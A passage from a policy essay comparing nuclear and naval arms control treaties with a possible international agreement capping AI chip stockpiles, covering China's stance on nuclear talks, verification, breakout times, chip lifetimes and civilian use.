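In July 2020, the Trump administration was pressing China to join its nuclear talks with Russia. Fu Cong, then the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, said China would "be happy to participate the next day" if the United States were ready to come down to China's level. He added that everyone knew this would not happen, and in an interview published by the ministry, he said he might not live to see it. CNN (2020) estimated that the United States would have had to eliminate more than 4,500 warheads to match China's 320.

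China, the lagging state, proposed leveling down, but it risked nothing by doing so because Washington was certain to refuse. The proposal is therefore poor evidence that Beijing would accept the inspections such an agreement requires.

China has since narrowed the gap by building. The Pentagon estimated that China's stockpile had reached the low 600s by 2024, and that production had slowed but was still on course for more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The last official count of American warheads, from 2023, was 3,748. The United States would have to give up 84% of its warheads to match 600, and 87% of its chips to go from 15 million H100e to 2 million.

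New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired on February 5, 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that Trump had declined a Russian offer to respect the treaty's main limits for another year and said he wanted talks that included China. China replied that its forces were on a totally different scale and that it would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage," according to Ahram Online's *China says it will not join nuclear talks 'at this stage'*.

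China's embassy in Washington gave a slightly softer answer in October. It said arms control talks were possible if the United States created the right conditions, above all by respecting China's key interests, according to the Russian state news agency's report *中国驻美使馆：对与美讨论军控持开放态度，但需美方创造条件* (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, 2026). A day later, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called it unfair, unreasonable and impossible to ask China to join disarmament talks at present, as 孟 (2026) reported in *特朗普称美正就无核化问题与中俄磋商，中方回应*.

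On November 19, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment had written in September that the United States and China had little prospect of reaching arms control agreements in the foreseeable future. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (2026), Zhao attributes the difficulty partly to each government's belief that its own strategy is defensive and the other's aggressive.

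The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis thinks the United States and Russia will not drop to China's level, and that verifying such a cut would take inspections beyond anything China has ever accepted. In *The 700 Club* (2026), Lewis suggests that each country instead promise to keep no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers:

| | Deployed long-range missiles and bombers |
|---|---|
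| United States (2022) | 659 |
| Russia (2022) | 540 |
| China (2025) | About 492 |
| China, if it filled every launcher | About 642 |
| Proposed limit | 700 |

The proposal looks practical because no country has to cut its holdings and satellites can do the counting. A chip limit above every country's current holdings would have to exceed the American stock, so China could increase its own about sevenfold. Inspectors would also have to go inside buildings to count the chips.

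China has more reason to bargain over chips than over warheads. It can build as many warheads as it wants, but it can't yet make enough advanced memory to catch up in chips. An American offer to cut its chips to China's level would also remove the kind of disparity that Beijing gives as its reason for staying out of nuclear talks, though China would still be reluctant to admit inspectors.

### How chips differ from ships and missiles

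Battleships and missiles cost their owners money every year, so the stronger side saved money by giving them up, whereas giving up chips would mean losing the income they earn. Hughes's $330 million was less than half a percent of annual US output at the time. The earlier upper estimate for scrapping 8 million H100e, $1 trillion, is about 3% of today's annual output, not counting the lost income. The government also owned the ships, while companies own most of the chips.

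The stronger sides in the three treaties also expected their leads to become too expensive or to shrink, whereas many people in Washington expect the lead in chips to grow if the government enforces its export controls. They might change their minds if Chinese chip production rose quickly or if the public became much more afraid of AI. The commitment problem, a leader's fear that its rival will exploit its weakness later, was milder in 1922 because the United States could have resumed building ships. The same would be true of chips as long as the factories were still running.

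#### Stocks that grow while diplomats work

Navies and armies change slowly enough for a treaty to take years. The text in ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) shows that the Washington treaty took effect in August 1923, 18 months after the signing. If chip stocks kept growing 2.5-fold a year and the computation needed for a forbidden run kept falling threefold, delays like those in the three treaties would have the following effects:

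| Delay | Length | Growth in chip stocks | Fall in computation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington treaty, from signing to legal force | 1.5 years | 4-fold | 5-fold |
| INF Treaty, from signing to the last missile | 3.4 years | 23-fold | 43-fold |
| CFE Treaty, from signing to the end of the main cuts | About 5 years | 98-fold | 243-fold |

After the shortest of these delays, the leading state in the worked example could break out in less than a day and a half instead of 29 days. A chip agreement therefore needs a freeze from the day of signing. The Washington treaty is a good model, because the US Navy stopped work on the ships it had agreed to give up two days after signing, long before it was legally required to.

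Production would also be harder to police under a chip ceiling than it was under the INF Treaty. That treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so producing even one was a violation. Under a chip ceiling, factories would keep making replacements, and inspectors would have to count every one. Stopping production for years would also be harder to accept. Countries could tolerate the Washington treaty's ten-year break in battleship construction because a battleship normally served for 20 years before its owner could replace it. If AI chips last about five years, a ten-year break would leave almost none in working order.

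Because chips have short lives, the leader could cut its stock more gently by not replacing them. The stock would shrink slowly at first, because rapid growth means most of it is new. If every chip lasted exactly five years, 60% of the leading state's stock would still be working after four years. The stock would take about four years and nine months to fall by the 80% that parity requires in the worked example. By then, better algorithms could have reduced the computation needed for breakout almost 190-fold, so this method would make the two states equal without making either one slow to break out.

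#### Quality and civilian use

The naval limits worked partly because they covered the size of each ship as well as the total tonnage. A chip agreement that limited only the number of chips would ignore how fast each one is. If each state could have 2 million chips, and the leader chose Google's TPUv7 while China used Huawei's Ascend 910C, the leader would have 4.6 million H100e and China about 1.5 million. Measuring in H100e corrects for this difference, but negotiators would have to update the unit as designs changed, and each side would want a formula that favored its own chips.

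The CFE Treaty counted old and modern tanks alike, and NATO members took advantage of this. Countries with surplus modern tanks gave them to allies such as Greece and Turkey, which scrapped older ones in their place. The leading state could similarly meet a limit on the number of chips by scrapping its oldest, which do the least computation per unit of electricity.

Of these cases, only the Baruch Plan was meant to control a technology with important civilian uses. It would have put the dangerous activities under an international authority and licensed everyone else. The MIRI draft's system of approved training runs resembles this approach. The plan failed before anyone could test whether such an authority could tell peaceful work from military work. INF inspectors had an easier task because the banned missiles had no civilian use.

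Civilian use would also make a cut harder to sustain. Almost nobody outside the armed forces missed the SS-20 missile once it was gone, but people who use AI services would notice a cut every day and could press each new American government to raise the ceiling.
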